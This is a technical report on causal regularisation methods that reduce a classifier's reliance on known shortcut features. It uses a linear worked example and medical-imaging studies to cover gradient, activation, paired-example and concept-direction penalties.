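# Causal regularisation penalties that reduce a model's dependence on a known shortcut feature

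## Shortcut features and what it means for a model to depend on one

A shortcut feature is an attribute that predicts the label in a model's training data, but whose link to the label can change once the model is in use. A model that relies on the shortcut does well on data like its training data and badly when the link weakens or reverses. If developers know the shortcut, they can add a term to the training loss that grows with the model's dependence on it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this causal regularisation because the right term depends on how the data was generated.

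Chest X-rays are a well-studied case. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from CheXpert, a public collection. They left out enough of the healthy women that 90% of the women in the training set had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. With a standard penalty on the size of its weights, the network reached an AUROC of 0.71 on new images with the same skew, but 0.62 on images where sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.) That gap is uncertain, because the standard errors were about 0.065 over five runs, but the experiment they adapted found larger drops. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, made sex and diagnosis coincide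 perfectly in training and tested on patients for whom the two were unrelated. Compared with training on unskewed data, AUROC for heart failure fell from 0.81 to 0.66 in a hospital cohort, and AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in one public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in another.

A model can use sex as a shortcut only because the images reveal it. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to identify sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.96 or higher, a task clinicians find hard. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) report that sex can be predicted with an AUROC of about 0.98 from chest X-rays but only 0.64 from photographs of the retina. When they mislabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, accuracy dropped significantly only where a classifier could tell the groups apart with an AUROC above 0.9.

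### Why ordinary training uses the shortcut

The simplest reason a model comes to depend on a shortcut is that the shortcut lowers the training loss. A small linear example shows this exactly, and later sections use it to compare the penalties. Let the label Y and the shortcut feature Z be standard normal variables with correlation 0.8 in the training data. The core feature C, the part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same, is Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The model is f = aC + bZ, and training minimises the expected squared error.

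Setting the derivatives of the error with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

2a + 0.8b = 1  
0.8a + b = 0.8

Their solution is a = 0.265 and b = 0.588, so the model puts more than twice as much weight on the shortcut as on the core feature. For any correlation ρ between Y and Z, the error is

(1 − a)² + a² + b² − 2(1 − a)bρ.

With these weights, the error is 0.265 at ρ = 0.8 and 1.649 at ρ = −0.8. A predictor that ignores Z has b = 0 and does best at a = 0.5. Its error is 0.5 for any ρ, because the term containing ρ disappears when b = 0.

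| Predictor | Error at ρ = 0.8 (training) | Error at ρ = 0 | Error at ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised (a = 0.265, b = 0.588) | 0.265 | 0.957 | 1.649 |
| Ignores Z (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the correlation reverses, the unpenalised model is worse than no model at all. Even without a reversal, it has higher error than the predictor that ignores Z once ρ drops below about 0.53.

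In this example Z carries real information about the label, since C is noisy. But a model can depend on a shortcut even when the core feature determines the label completely, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one input equal to the label, a second input (the shortcut) that agreed with the label in 90% of cases and was ten times larger in scale, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The classifier was right on every training example but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

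Their explanation is that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent moves toward the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin. A large-scale shortcut needs only a small weight to classify the 90% of examples where it predicts the label, and small weights on the noise inputs are enough to memorise the rest. Together, these weights have a smaller norm than those of any classifier that relies more on the core feature.

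A model may also depend on a shortcut because it learns the shortcut first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network trained on data where the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs and a third input, the shortcut, usually agrees with the label. They prove that stochastic gradient descent learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that its growth then suppresses the true signal. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy tends to 1 on examples that agree with it and to 0 on those that do not, even when there is enough data to learn exclusive-or without the shortcut. For a correlation of fixed strength, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal but keeps the shortcut too.

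### The penalised loss

The remedies in this report share one form:

total loss = training loss + λ × penalty

The penalty strength λ is a number, zero or greater, that sets how much the penalty counts relative to the fit to the training data. Weight decay, the most common penalty in machine learning, also has this form. Its penalty is the sum of the squared weights, a² + b² in the running example, so it treats the core feature and the shortcut the same way.

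Weight decay with λ = 1 gives a = 0.254 and b = 0.299, which halves b and barely changes a. But b never falls below 0.8 times a, however large λ becomes, so weight decay can remove the shortcut only by shrinking the whole model to zero. The reduction in b also depends on the units of Z. If Z is recorded on a scale ten times larger, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the model needs a weight only a tenth as large for the same effect, and weight decay has little effect on that weight. The same λ = 1 then gives a = 0.155 and an effective b of 0.669, so weight decay has increased the model's reliance on the shortcut.

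Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, reach a similar conclusion about general-purpose penalties. They find that squared penalties suppress causal features along with shortcuts, and that a penalty on absolute values can keep the shortcut and drop a causal feature that closely tracks it. But they also argue that a squared penalty can never enlarge the shortcut's own coefficient. The rescaled example is a counterexample, because squared penalties shrink a model's weights along the principal directions of the data, which does not guarantee that each weight shrinks.

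A penalty on a named feature is narrower. In the running example it would act only on b, so a can rise to 0.5 as b goes to zero. Makar and colleagues describe the same contrast for linear models with many inputs. Weight decay limits the length of the whole weight vector, while their penalty limits only its component along the direction in which the average input differs between the two values of Z. Someone has to name the feature, and most of the methods also need shortcut labels, meaning a recorded value of Z for each training example. If Z is a patient's sex, for example, hospital records often contain it, and the trained model does not need it to make a prediction.

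### Three meanings of "depends on Z"

A penalty on dependence needs a definition of dependence, and there are at least three in use.

A model is sensitive to Z if its output changes when Z changes and the other inputs are held fixed. In the running example, the sensitivity is the derivative of f with respect to Z, which is b. An X-ray has no single input for sex, so measuring sensitivity to sex requires finding a direction in the network's internal activations that represents it.

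Statistical dependence, or association, means that the output carries information about Z. It depends on both the model and the population, and a model with no sensitivity to Z can still be strongly associated with it. For example, f = 0.5C does not use Z, but its correlation with Z is 0.57 because both f and Z are correlated with the label. Likewise, any useful X-ray model will give women higher scores on average in a population where pneumonia is more common among women. Among examples with the same label, 0.5C has no association with Z, since only the independent noise in C varies. Conversely, f = C − 0.8Z is sensitive to Z but has no correlation with it over the population, because the −0.8Z term cancels the association that comes in through C.

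The third meaning is counterfactual: would the output have been different if Z had been different? Write X for the whole input and X(z) for the input that would have arisen had Z taken the value z, with everything that Z does not affect left as it was. Veitch and colleagues call a model f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, except possibly on a set of cases with probability zero. In the running example Z has no effect on C, so changing Z from z′ to z changes the output by b(z − z′), and the model is invariant exactly when b = 0.

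Here sensitivity and the counterfactual definition agree, but they disagree when Z affects other inputs. Suppose the data contain a second column W that copies Z, and the model is 0.265C + 0.588W. Its derivative with respect to Z is zero, but if Z had been different, W and the output would have been different too. This situation is normal for images. Sex, for example, affects many parts of an X-ray, and Jabbour and colleagues' networks attended to breast tissue and the shoulder blades.

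An outcome can also be statistically independent of a variable and still depend on it counterfactually. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example with two fair coins, Z and U, and an outcome that is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The outcome is independent of Z, yet flipping Z would always change it. They use the example to distinguish the strict definition from a weaker, distributional one, which requires only that the outcome have the same probabilities under z and z′. The outcome meets the weaker definition but violates the strict one for every individual. Theorems show that counterfactual invariance implies certain independences that can be tested in data, but those independences do not imply counterfactual invariance.

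Studies of medical models often check whether a model's internal features encode an attribute. This tests only for association, and it can be a poor guide to whether the model uses the attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) compared X-ray models that encoded age about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in models trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on skewed data.

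Removing the attribute from the features and measuring the drop in accuracy is closer to a test of sensitivity, but a drop can have two explanations. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, erased the directions for age and sex from the features of six image models, and disease prediction got worse in all twelve settings. The classifier may have used age because age predicted the diagnosis. Or the disease may change the image in the same way that ageing does, as glaucoma changes the optic disc, so that the erasure also removed signs of disease. Sharma therefore repeated the test on pairs of sick and healthy patients matched for age and, where numbers allowed, sex. Erasure then caused no drop above the test's resolution of 0.005 AUROC, which favours the shortcut explanation.

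Counterfactual tests need images that were never taken, so researchers generate them. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to produce sixteen versions of each chest X-ray, varying the patient's sex and age. It compared an ordinary classifier with three trained on data that linked sex to the diagnosis increasingly strongly. On the real images the loss was similar, at 0.444 for the ordinary classifier and between 0.443 and 0.453 for the others. Averaging each prediction over the sixteen versions gave a loss of 0.501 for the ordinary classifier and about 0.61 for all three biased ones. The test therefore detected the bias but barely distinguished between its levels. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) did find a graded response, using the view from which the X-ray was taken as the suspect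 variable. As the view's spurious link to fluid around the lungs grew over ten levels, the share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%, while AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Both results depend on the quality of the generator. If it alters signs of disease when it changes the patient's sex, a model that does not depend on sex will appear to depend on it.

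### What makes a penalty causal

Training data alone cannot show whether to penalise a model's dependence on Z, because two different processes could have produced the running example with exactly the same joint distribution of Y, Z and C. In one, the correlation between Y and Z comes from how the data were collected, as when a hospital happens to contribute mostly sick women. The correlation may then reverse at the next hospital, and a model trained without a penalty risks an error of 1.649. In the other, Z is a cause of the label, with Y equal to 0.8Z plus noise of variance 0.36, and C equal to Y plus noise as before. The correlation then holds wherever the same mechanism operates, and removing Z raises the error from 0.265 to 0.5 with no benefit.

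Jones and Glocker point out that for any training set one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. Every method for reducing bias therefore rests on causal assumptions and, in their view, on ethical assumptions about which pathways a model may use. A penalty is causal in this sense when the choice of what to penalise is based on a claim about how the data arose, whatever the penalty's mathematical form. That claim also affects which of the three kinds of dependence to penalise. Veitch and colleagues find that a penalty suited to one causal structure can fail on another.

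The claim that a feature is a shortcut has to come from people who know the domain. Makar and colleagues accept this as a limitation of their method, and the X-ray case shows why it is hard to avoid. Jabbour and colleagues treat age as a shortcut when a skewed sample ties it to heart failure, but also point out that older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia and that a model may be better for learning this.

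## Penalising the gradient with respect to the shortcut input

When a shortcut sits at known positions in the input, such as one column of a table or one corner of an image, a penalty can directly reduce the model's sensitivity to those positions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced this method for neural networks. It uses the input gradient, which is the list of derivatives of a model's output with respect to each input value. Other researchers had used this gradient to explain predictions, because a large derivative means that a small change to that input would change the output. Ross and colleagues added it to the training loss so that an expert who saw a wrong explanation could also correct the model.

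### The masked gradient loss

Their loss is the sum of three terms:

Cross-entropy: −Σ y(n,k) log p(n,k)  
Gradient penalty: λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k)]²  
Weight decay: λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

p(n,k) is the probability that the model assigns to class k on example n, and y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. x(n,d) is the input value at position d of example n, and the θᵢ are the model's weights. Someone has to supply the mask A, where A(n,d) is 1 if the input at that position should not matter and 0 otherwise. The gradient penalty sums squared derivatives only for inputs where A(n,d) is 1, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.

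Ross and colleagues differentiated the log-probabilities because this worked better in practice than differentiating the probabilities. The two-class case suggests why. If p is the probability of one class, the derivative of p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the model's score (the log-odds), so it is close to zero wherever the model is confident. The derivative of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the score, so where the model is confident it stays close in size to the score's derivative. At p = 0.5 this factor is zero, so there is no penalty where the model gives both classes the same probability.

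A penalty could also push gradients up on the inputs that should matter. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. Even a good model should have small gradients on relevant inputs when an example lies far from the class boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant input is always zero.

The mask can differ between examples, and an example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that if the mask covers every input feature, the penalty becomes a general preference for smooth models, close to a 1992 method called double backpropagation.

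### What the first experiments found

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers. For Decoy MNIST, they placed a grey 4 × 4 square in a random corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. An unpenalised network scored 99.6% on the training data and 55% on the test data. When a mask marked the squares for the gradient penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

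Another dataset combined four flower measurements with thirty tumour measurements, so that both groups predicted the label. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but removing the flower columns from the test data lowered it to 81%. Networks trained with a mask on those columns had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

They also measured how many masks the method needs. In a set of 5 × 5 colour images, two rules separated the classes perfectly: the four corners had the same colour, or the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differed. Without a penalty, the networks learned the corner rule every time. Masking the corners in about 1,000 examples, 5% of the data, made them switch to the other rule, and 50 masks were enough if every training batch included masked examples. Below a certain number of training examples, forbidding the corner rule lowered accuracy,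 perhaps because the other rule is harder to learn.

We cannot choose λ₁ by ordinary validation because the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. Values ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than guessing.

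In these tests the experimenters had planted the shortcut and could mask it exactly. For natural images someone usually has to draw the masks, but some training pipelines produce them automatically. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, used an image generator to change the surroundings of the object in each training image, then used the changed pixels as the mask. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land, accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the edited images, and 80.7% with the edited images and the gradient penalty. On two other datasets, which were not built around a background shortcut, the penalty added less than one percentage point.

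The control experiments show that the gain comes from specifying the correct region. In a task where the network had to locate a bird in a photograph, accuracy was 62.3% without a penalty and 65.1% when the penalty used the correct mask. It was 61.1% when the penalty covered the whole image and 60.5% when the mask was random. However, the mask can be somewhat inaccurate, since enlarging or shrinking the object region by 30% on Waterbirds lowered accuracy by less than one point.

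### One training step

The penalty contains a derivative, and training has to differentiate it again. One step runs as follows:

1. The network computes its predictions and the cross-entropy.
2. A first backward pass computes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to every input value, and the software keeps a record of the calculation.
3. The program multiplies these derivatives by the mask, squares them, sums them, multiplies the sum by λ₁ and adds the result to the loss.
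4. A second backward pass differentiates the total with respect to the weights. It runs back through the first backward pass as well as through the network, because the input gradient itself depends on the weights.

The step never needs the full matrix of second derivatives, so it takes a modest multiple of the computation of an ordinary step. Measured slowdowns differ widely. Nagano and colleagues found that the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) rose from 140 to 150 seconds, and memory use from 10 to 14 GB. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, found that training VGG-16, a common image network, slowed from 12.1 to 2.6 batches per second, while memory use rose from 4.4 to 9.7 GB. Part of the difference may come from how much of each epoch goes to other work, such as loading images.

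### The penalty in the running example

In the linear model f = aC + bZ, the sensitivity to Z is b for every example, so a gradient penalty on Z is λb². This is weight decay (ridge regression) on a single coefficient. Setting the derivatives of the penalised error to zero gives

2a + 0.8b = 1  
0.8a + (1 + λ)b = 0.8

and the solution is

b = 0.4 / (0.68 + λ), a = 0.5 − 0.4b.

With λ = 1, b falls from 0.588 to 0.238 and a rises from 0.265 to 0.405. Weight decay of the same strength lowers b to 0.299. When the correlation is reversed, the penalty reduces the error from 1.649 to 0.802, but on data like the training data it raises the error from 0.265 to 0.348.

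The units of Z matter here, as they do for weight decay. If a change of units multiplies the values of Z by ten, the penalty for the same effect is a hundredth as large, and λ = 1 leaves an effective b of 0.580. A larger λ makes up for this, but standardising the inputs first avoids the problem.

As λ grows, the model approaches the one that ignores Z, which deleting Z from the data would also produce. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that deletion is better whenever the shortcut is known, because it is simpler and more effective than a penalty. This is hard to dispute when Z is a single column in a table. When Z is a region of an image, deletion requires an accurate mask for every training image, and probably for every image in use as well, since the network would otherwise receive content that was absent from training. The penalty can work with masks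 for a small share of the training images and needs none after training. Ross and colleagues also preferred a soft penalty because hand-drawn masks may be partly wrong.

### Small gradients with large effects

A derivative describes a model only in the immediate neighbourhood of an example. Suppose that Z takes the values −1 and 1, and that a network contains the function

h(Z) = ReLU(Z + 0.5) − ReLU(Z − 0.5),

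where ReLU, the most common unit in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function h is 0 for any Z below −0.5 and 1 for any Z above 0.5, and it rises in a straight line between them. Its slope is zero at both values that occur in the data. The network can put any weight it likes on h, so that swapping Z changes the prediction completely, and the gradient penalty is still zero for every λ.

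This escape depends on gaps in the data. If Z is normally distributed, as in the running example, a function that varies with Z must have a nonzero slope where some of the data lie. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a normal variable with variance 1 or less contributes no more variance to the output than the average squared slope. This guarantee holds for the whole population, but in a finite training set a flexible network can still place its steep parts between the examples.

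A strong penalty can drive training towards flat regions. Ross observed this in a small network on a two-dimensional problem, with a penalty on the entire gradient. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, the network learned to set the gradient to zero in some areas, usually near the edge of the training data. Penalising second derivatives avoided the problem in that example, but calculating them exactly multiplies the amount of computation by the number of inputs, which is more than 150,000 for a typical photograph.

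Zhang and colleagues provide evidence from realistic networks. They added short text tags to the corners of knee X-rays, a different tag for each of five arthritis grades, and trained VGG-16 to predict the grade. Without a penalty, the average error was 0.000 grades, and it rose to 1.587 when they assigned the tags at random in the test images. With the gradient penalty, the error rose from 0.275 to 1.167, so the network still relied heavily on the tags. Yet its gradient on the tags was small, with only 2% of the tag pixels among the quarter of pixels with the largest gradients, compared with 66% in the unpenalised network and 25% by chance. In all four of the deeper layers they examined, the tags still produced some of the strongest activations.

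Even without a penalty, input gradients could understate a network's reliance on a shortcut. In the same study, an unpenalised DenseNet-121 network learned to detect pneumonia from children's chest X-rays with similar tags. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.994 to 0.426 when the tags were swapped between sick and healthy patients, so it relied heavily on the tags. Yet only 8% of the tag pixels were in the top quarter by gradient.

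### Penalising activations instead

Zhang and colleagues' own method, the targeted activation penalty, penalises activations inside the network. They used convolutional networks, whose layers preserve an image's spatial layout, so a region of the input corresponds to a region of each layer. The method shrinks the mask to fit each of several layers spread through the network, and the penalty is the sum of the activations under it. Training pushes the ReLU units in the region towards zero output, and a unit whose output stays at zero passes on neither a signal nor a gradient. The forward pass already computes the activations, so the penalty needs no second differentiation. On VGG-16, training ran at 11.8 batches per second, almost as fast as without a penalty, and used no extra memory.

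The table gives the error, in grades of arthritis, on knee X-rays with randomly assigned tags. The last column comes from networks trained on images without informative tags.

| Network | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Activation penalty | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 1.650 | 1.233 | 0.623 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.641 | 1.224 | 0.607 | 0.602 |
| VGG-16 | 1.587 | 1.167 | 0.587 | 0.490 |

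The gradient penalty did better in other experiments. On the chest X-rays, it worked about as well as the activation penalty for VGG-16 but failed for DenseNet-121. On Decoy MNIST with a shallow network, it scored slightly higher than the activation penalty, 98.7% against 97.9%. It seems to become less effective as the network gets deeper and the task gets harder.

Zhang and colleagues had an advantage in all of these results because they chose λ by testing on validation images in which they had broken the link between tag and label. Someone who can break that link in the validation data could often break it in the training data too, and would then hardly need a penalty.

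The activation penalty also requires masks, but rough ones can be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a set of clean images 1% the size of the training data, then masked the pixels to which it was least sensitive. The teacher was poor at the task, with an F-score of 0.668 on chest X-rays with swapped tags, but networks trained with its masks scored between 0.898 and 0.935 on the same test. The teacher's masks worked less well on the knee X-rays. VGG-16 kept much of its dependence on the tags, with its error rising from 0.206 to 0.890, and ResNet-18 barely learned the task.

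Gradients only describe how a model responds to small changes around an input, so another approach is to train for stability over all the values the masked region could take. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes two ways to do this. One searches for the most damaging change to the region, and the other computes bounds on the output that hold for every permitted change. Both did better than earlier methods on four datasets, and adding a light gradient penalty improved them further. But the search is slow, and the bounds scale poorly to large networks.

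### Binary shortcuts and matched pairs

Many shortcuts are binary, such as a tag that is present or absent. A network also assigns outputs to the values in between, so it has a derivative, but the data do not constrain those outputs because no example takes those values. The natural measure of sensitivity is a finite difference, the change in output between two inputs that differ only in Z. With Z coded as −1 and 1, the difference in the linear model is 2b, so penalising its square has the same effect as a gradient penalty with λ four times as large. For the step function h, the difference is the full weight on h, although the gradient is zero.

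*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) builds a training method on such differences. It uses pairs of images with the same content but different values of the shortcut, for example one bird pasted onto a water background and a land background. Each training step first makes a corrective update to the weights, which brings the network's internal representations of the two images closer together. This update also keeps images of different classes a minimum distance apart, because the network could otherwise match the pair by representing all images alike. The step then makes an ordinary update on the labels. If the network still assigns different classes to the two images in too many pairs, the method rescales the ordinary update to a fraction of the length of the corrective one. The balance between accuracy and invariance therefore adjusts during training, unlike with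 a fixed λ.

The gains were large where the pairs were clean. On digits whose colour predicted the label in training but had the opposite meaning in the test data, accuracy rose from 16.1% to 72.8%, close to the 73.1% of a network given only greyscale images. On a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched in training, 124 pairs raised worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background) from 37.9% to 86.3%, and 40 pairs raised it to 83.9%. A method that uses input gradients to penalise reliance on anything outside a box around the bird reached 56.1%. This comparison slightly favours the pairs, because they include birds on the wrong background, which the training data lack and boxes cannot supply.

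Pairs are harder to make when the shortcut is part of the subject. Surner and colleagues used photographs of faces in which gender predicted hair colour, and used an image editor to change the person's gender but not their hair colour. The edits also introduced artefacts and other changes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. A method that used shortcut labels for all the training images reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. The extra update roughly tripled computation, or raised it by half when the batches of pairs were a quarter as large.

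### Copies of the shortcut outside the mask

A gradient penalty also fails if the input contains the shortcut twice and the mask covers only one copy. Suppose again that a second column W copies Z, and that the model is f = aC + bZ + wW with a penalty of λb². The predictions on the training data depend on b and w only through their sum, so for any λ above zero the best solution puts all the shortcut's weight on W, the unmasked column. The penalty is then zero, and the error after a reversal is the same as with no penalty.

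An imperfect copy is nearly as harmful. Let W be Z plus independent noise of variance v, and let λ be so large that b is zero. The model then puts a weight of

w = 0.4 / (0.68 + v)

on the copy, which is the earlier formula with v in place of λ. In other words, an infinitely strong penalty on Z protects the model only as much as a penalty of strength v would have done without the copy. With v = 0.1, w is 0.513 and the error after a reversal is 1.452.

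Real data contain many such copies, since an attribute like sex or race tends to correlate with many other columns. Dimanov and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can suppress the reported importance of a protected attribute under many standard explanation methods while leaving the model's output almost unchanged. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites this result as a reason not to measure unfairness with such explanations. A small gradient on the named column is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the attribute.

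Pairs solve the problem if every copy changes along with Z. When Z and W both go from −1 to 1, the output changes by 2(b + w), so moving weight between the columns no longer reduces the penalty. Such a pair approximates the counterfactual comparison of X(z) with X(z′). If only Z changes, the pair misses the model's dependence on W, as the gradient does.

The alternative is to mark the core feature and penalise everything else, as Nagano and colleagues did when they masked everything around the object. This also penalises any copies of the shortcut, without anyone having to find them. But the penalty becomes weaker, because the model can spread its weight across the copies. If a mask covers n identical copies, the penalty is smallest when they share the weight equally, and the effect is then the same as penalising a single column with strength λ/n. For example, the grey square in Decoy MNIST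 has sixteen pixels of the same shade, so penalising all of them with strength λ is like penalising one with strength λ/16.

Tao and Shokri also ask annotators to mark the right features, because they consider this easier than listing every mistake a model might make. They reject the gradient penalty because the gradients of the label loss and the penalty can point in opposite directions and stall training. Their method alternates between two stages. The first is an ordinary update on the labels. In the second, the network processes each image twice, once whole and once with everything outside the marked region removed. Training then adjusts a single added layer until the features of the whole image resemble those of the marked region.

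They tested this on small datasets with a planted shortcut, and measured accuracy on images without it. For two bird species that differ mainly in beak size, with 60 training images and a coloured square as the shortcut, accuracy was 69.8% with ordinary training, 73.3% with a gradient penalty and 87.8% with the new method. For 1,000 simple drawings of foxes and cats, the accuracies were 60.1%, 60.5% and 72.8%. These results are evidence against the gradient penalty for teaching a network the right features. They are weaker evidence about its use against a known shortcut, because the annotations marked the beak or the head and never the planted square. When Ross and colleagues masked the shortcut itself, the penalty restored accuracy completely.

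Tao and Shokri estimate that marking a region costs 3.6 cents per image and a label costs 1.2 cents. They conclude that annotations are cheaper than more data, but their figures support this only for very small datasets. On the drawings without a planted shortcut, 50 annotated images costing $2.40 gave about the same accuracy as 500 images with labels alone costing $6.00 (75.0% and 75.4%). But 500 annotated images, at $24, did no better than 1,500 labelled ones, at $18. The comparison changes when the training data contain a shortcut, because more labelled images of the same kind would not remove it.

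A mask cannot separate the shortcut from the core feature when both occupy the same pixels, as sex and signs of disease can in a chest X-ray. In such cases, the penalty has to act on a direction in the network's internal representation.

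## Penalising sensitivity along a direction inside the network

A mask does not help when the shortcut has no particular location. If one hospital's X-rays are brighter than another's, every pixel differs, so the mask would have to cover the whole image, including the signs of disease. Faint scanner noise and writing style in a text raise the same problem. But a network that uses such an attribute has to represent it somewhere in its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If those numbers differ consistently between examples with and without the attribute, a vector h, called a concept direction, can describe the difference. Training can then penalise the network's sensitivity along h.

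Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced this penalty in *From Hope to Safety* as Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). It needs a shortcut label for each example used to find h, but no masks. They tested it on image classifiers, but the formula is not specific to images.

### From labelled examples to a penalty

RR-ClArC corrects a network that has already learned the shortcut. Choose one layer, and write u(x) for its activations on input x and g for the later layers, which turn those activations into an output. The method has four steps:

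1. Someone labels examples from one class as having the attribute or not.
2. A program computes h from the activations of these examples at the chosen layer.
3. The developer freezes that layer and all earlier ones, so that their weights no longer change.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the remaining layers to minimise cross-entropy + λ(∇g(u(x)) · h)².

The gradient ∇g(u(x)) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. Its dot product with h is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along h. Penalising this rate applies the previous section's gradient penalty to a direction in the activations instead of an input position.

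The third step is necessary because h describes the attribute only for the layers that produced it. If those layers could change, training might lower the penalty by encoding brightness along another direction, leaving the network as dependent on brightness as before. Freezing them also saves time, since the extra derivatives only go back to the chosen layer. For VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found that RR-ClArC made each training epoch about 20% longer, while the input-gradient loss made it 73% longer. For EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC took at most 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, and the input-gradient loss took up to thirteen times as long.

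The running example shows why the labelled examples should come from one class. If C and Z are two activations, the model aC + bZ has gradient (a, b). Among examples with the same label, C does not vary with Z, so h is (0, 1) and the penalty is λb², as before. Over the whole population, C rises by 0.8 on average for each unit of Z, because both are correlated with the label, so h is (0.8, 1) and the penalty is λ(0.8a + b)². As λ grows, the model approaches 0.265C − 0.212Z. Its error on the training distribution is then 0.905, only slightly better than always predicting 0. When Z is uncorrelated with the label, its error is 0.656, compared with 0.5 for the model that ignores Z.

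### Networks with many classes

A classifier has one output score per class, so the penalty needs a rule for combining them. Dreyer and colleagues multiply each class's score by the corresponding number in a list m, add the results, and penalise the gradient of the sum.

If every element of m is 1, the penalty can miss sensitivities that cancel. For example, if moving one unit along h raises one class's score by 3 and lowers another's by 3, the penalty is zero, even though the attribute strongly affects which class wins. Dreyer and colleagues set each element to 1 or −1 at random for every example. The two effects then cancel half the time and combine to 6 or −6 the other half, which gives a penalty of 36. The average penalty is therefore 18, the sum of the two squared sensitivities. With more classes, the average is still the sum of the squared sensitivities, because the cross terms average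 to zero. This improved results slightly in their tests.

Setting m to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest corrects only that class. This is useful when an attribute is a shortcut for one class and a legitimate feature of another. Dreyer and colleagues inserted a timestamp into half of ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet's 1,000 classes also include digital clocks and scoreboards, and recognising them requires features similar to a timestamp. Correcting VGG-16 for all classes lowered accuracy on the classes that respond most strongly to timestamps, while correcting it for tench alone hardly changed accuracy on those classes.

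### Finding the direction

The usual way to find h is to train a linear classifier to separate activations with the attribute from activations without it, and to use the classifier's weights as the direction. But the direction that best separates two groups does not always point from one group to the other.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use two activations to explain why a classifier's direction can differ from the attribute's true direction. Suppose the attribute adds 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). Both activations also contain noise unrelated to the attribute, with variance 0.6 each and covariance 0.5. A classifier can subtract part of the second activation to cancel noise in the first, and the best separating direction is (1, −0.83). Along this direction, the groups with and without the attribute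 are still 1 apart, but the noise variance falls from 0.6 to 0.18. It therefore detects the attribute better than (1, 0) does, but it points 40 degrees away from the true direction. If training penalises sensitivity along it, a network with gradient (0.83, 1) incurs no penalty, yet adding the attribute still changes the output by 0.83.

The alternative is to use the covariance between the activations and the shortcut label t:

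h = cov(u, t) / var(t)

For a label with two values, Pahde and colleagues prove that h is the average activation with the attribute minus the average without it. In the example, the noise averages out, so h is (1, 0).

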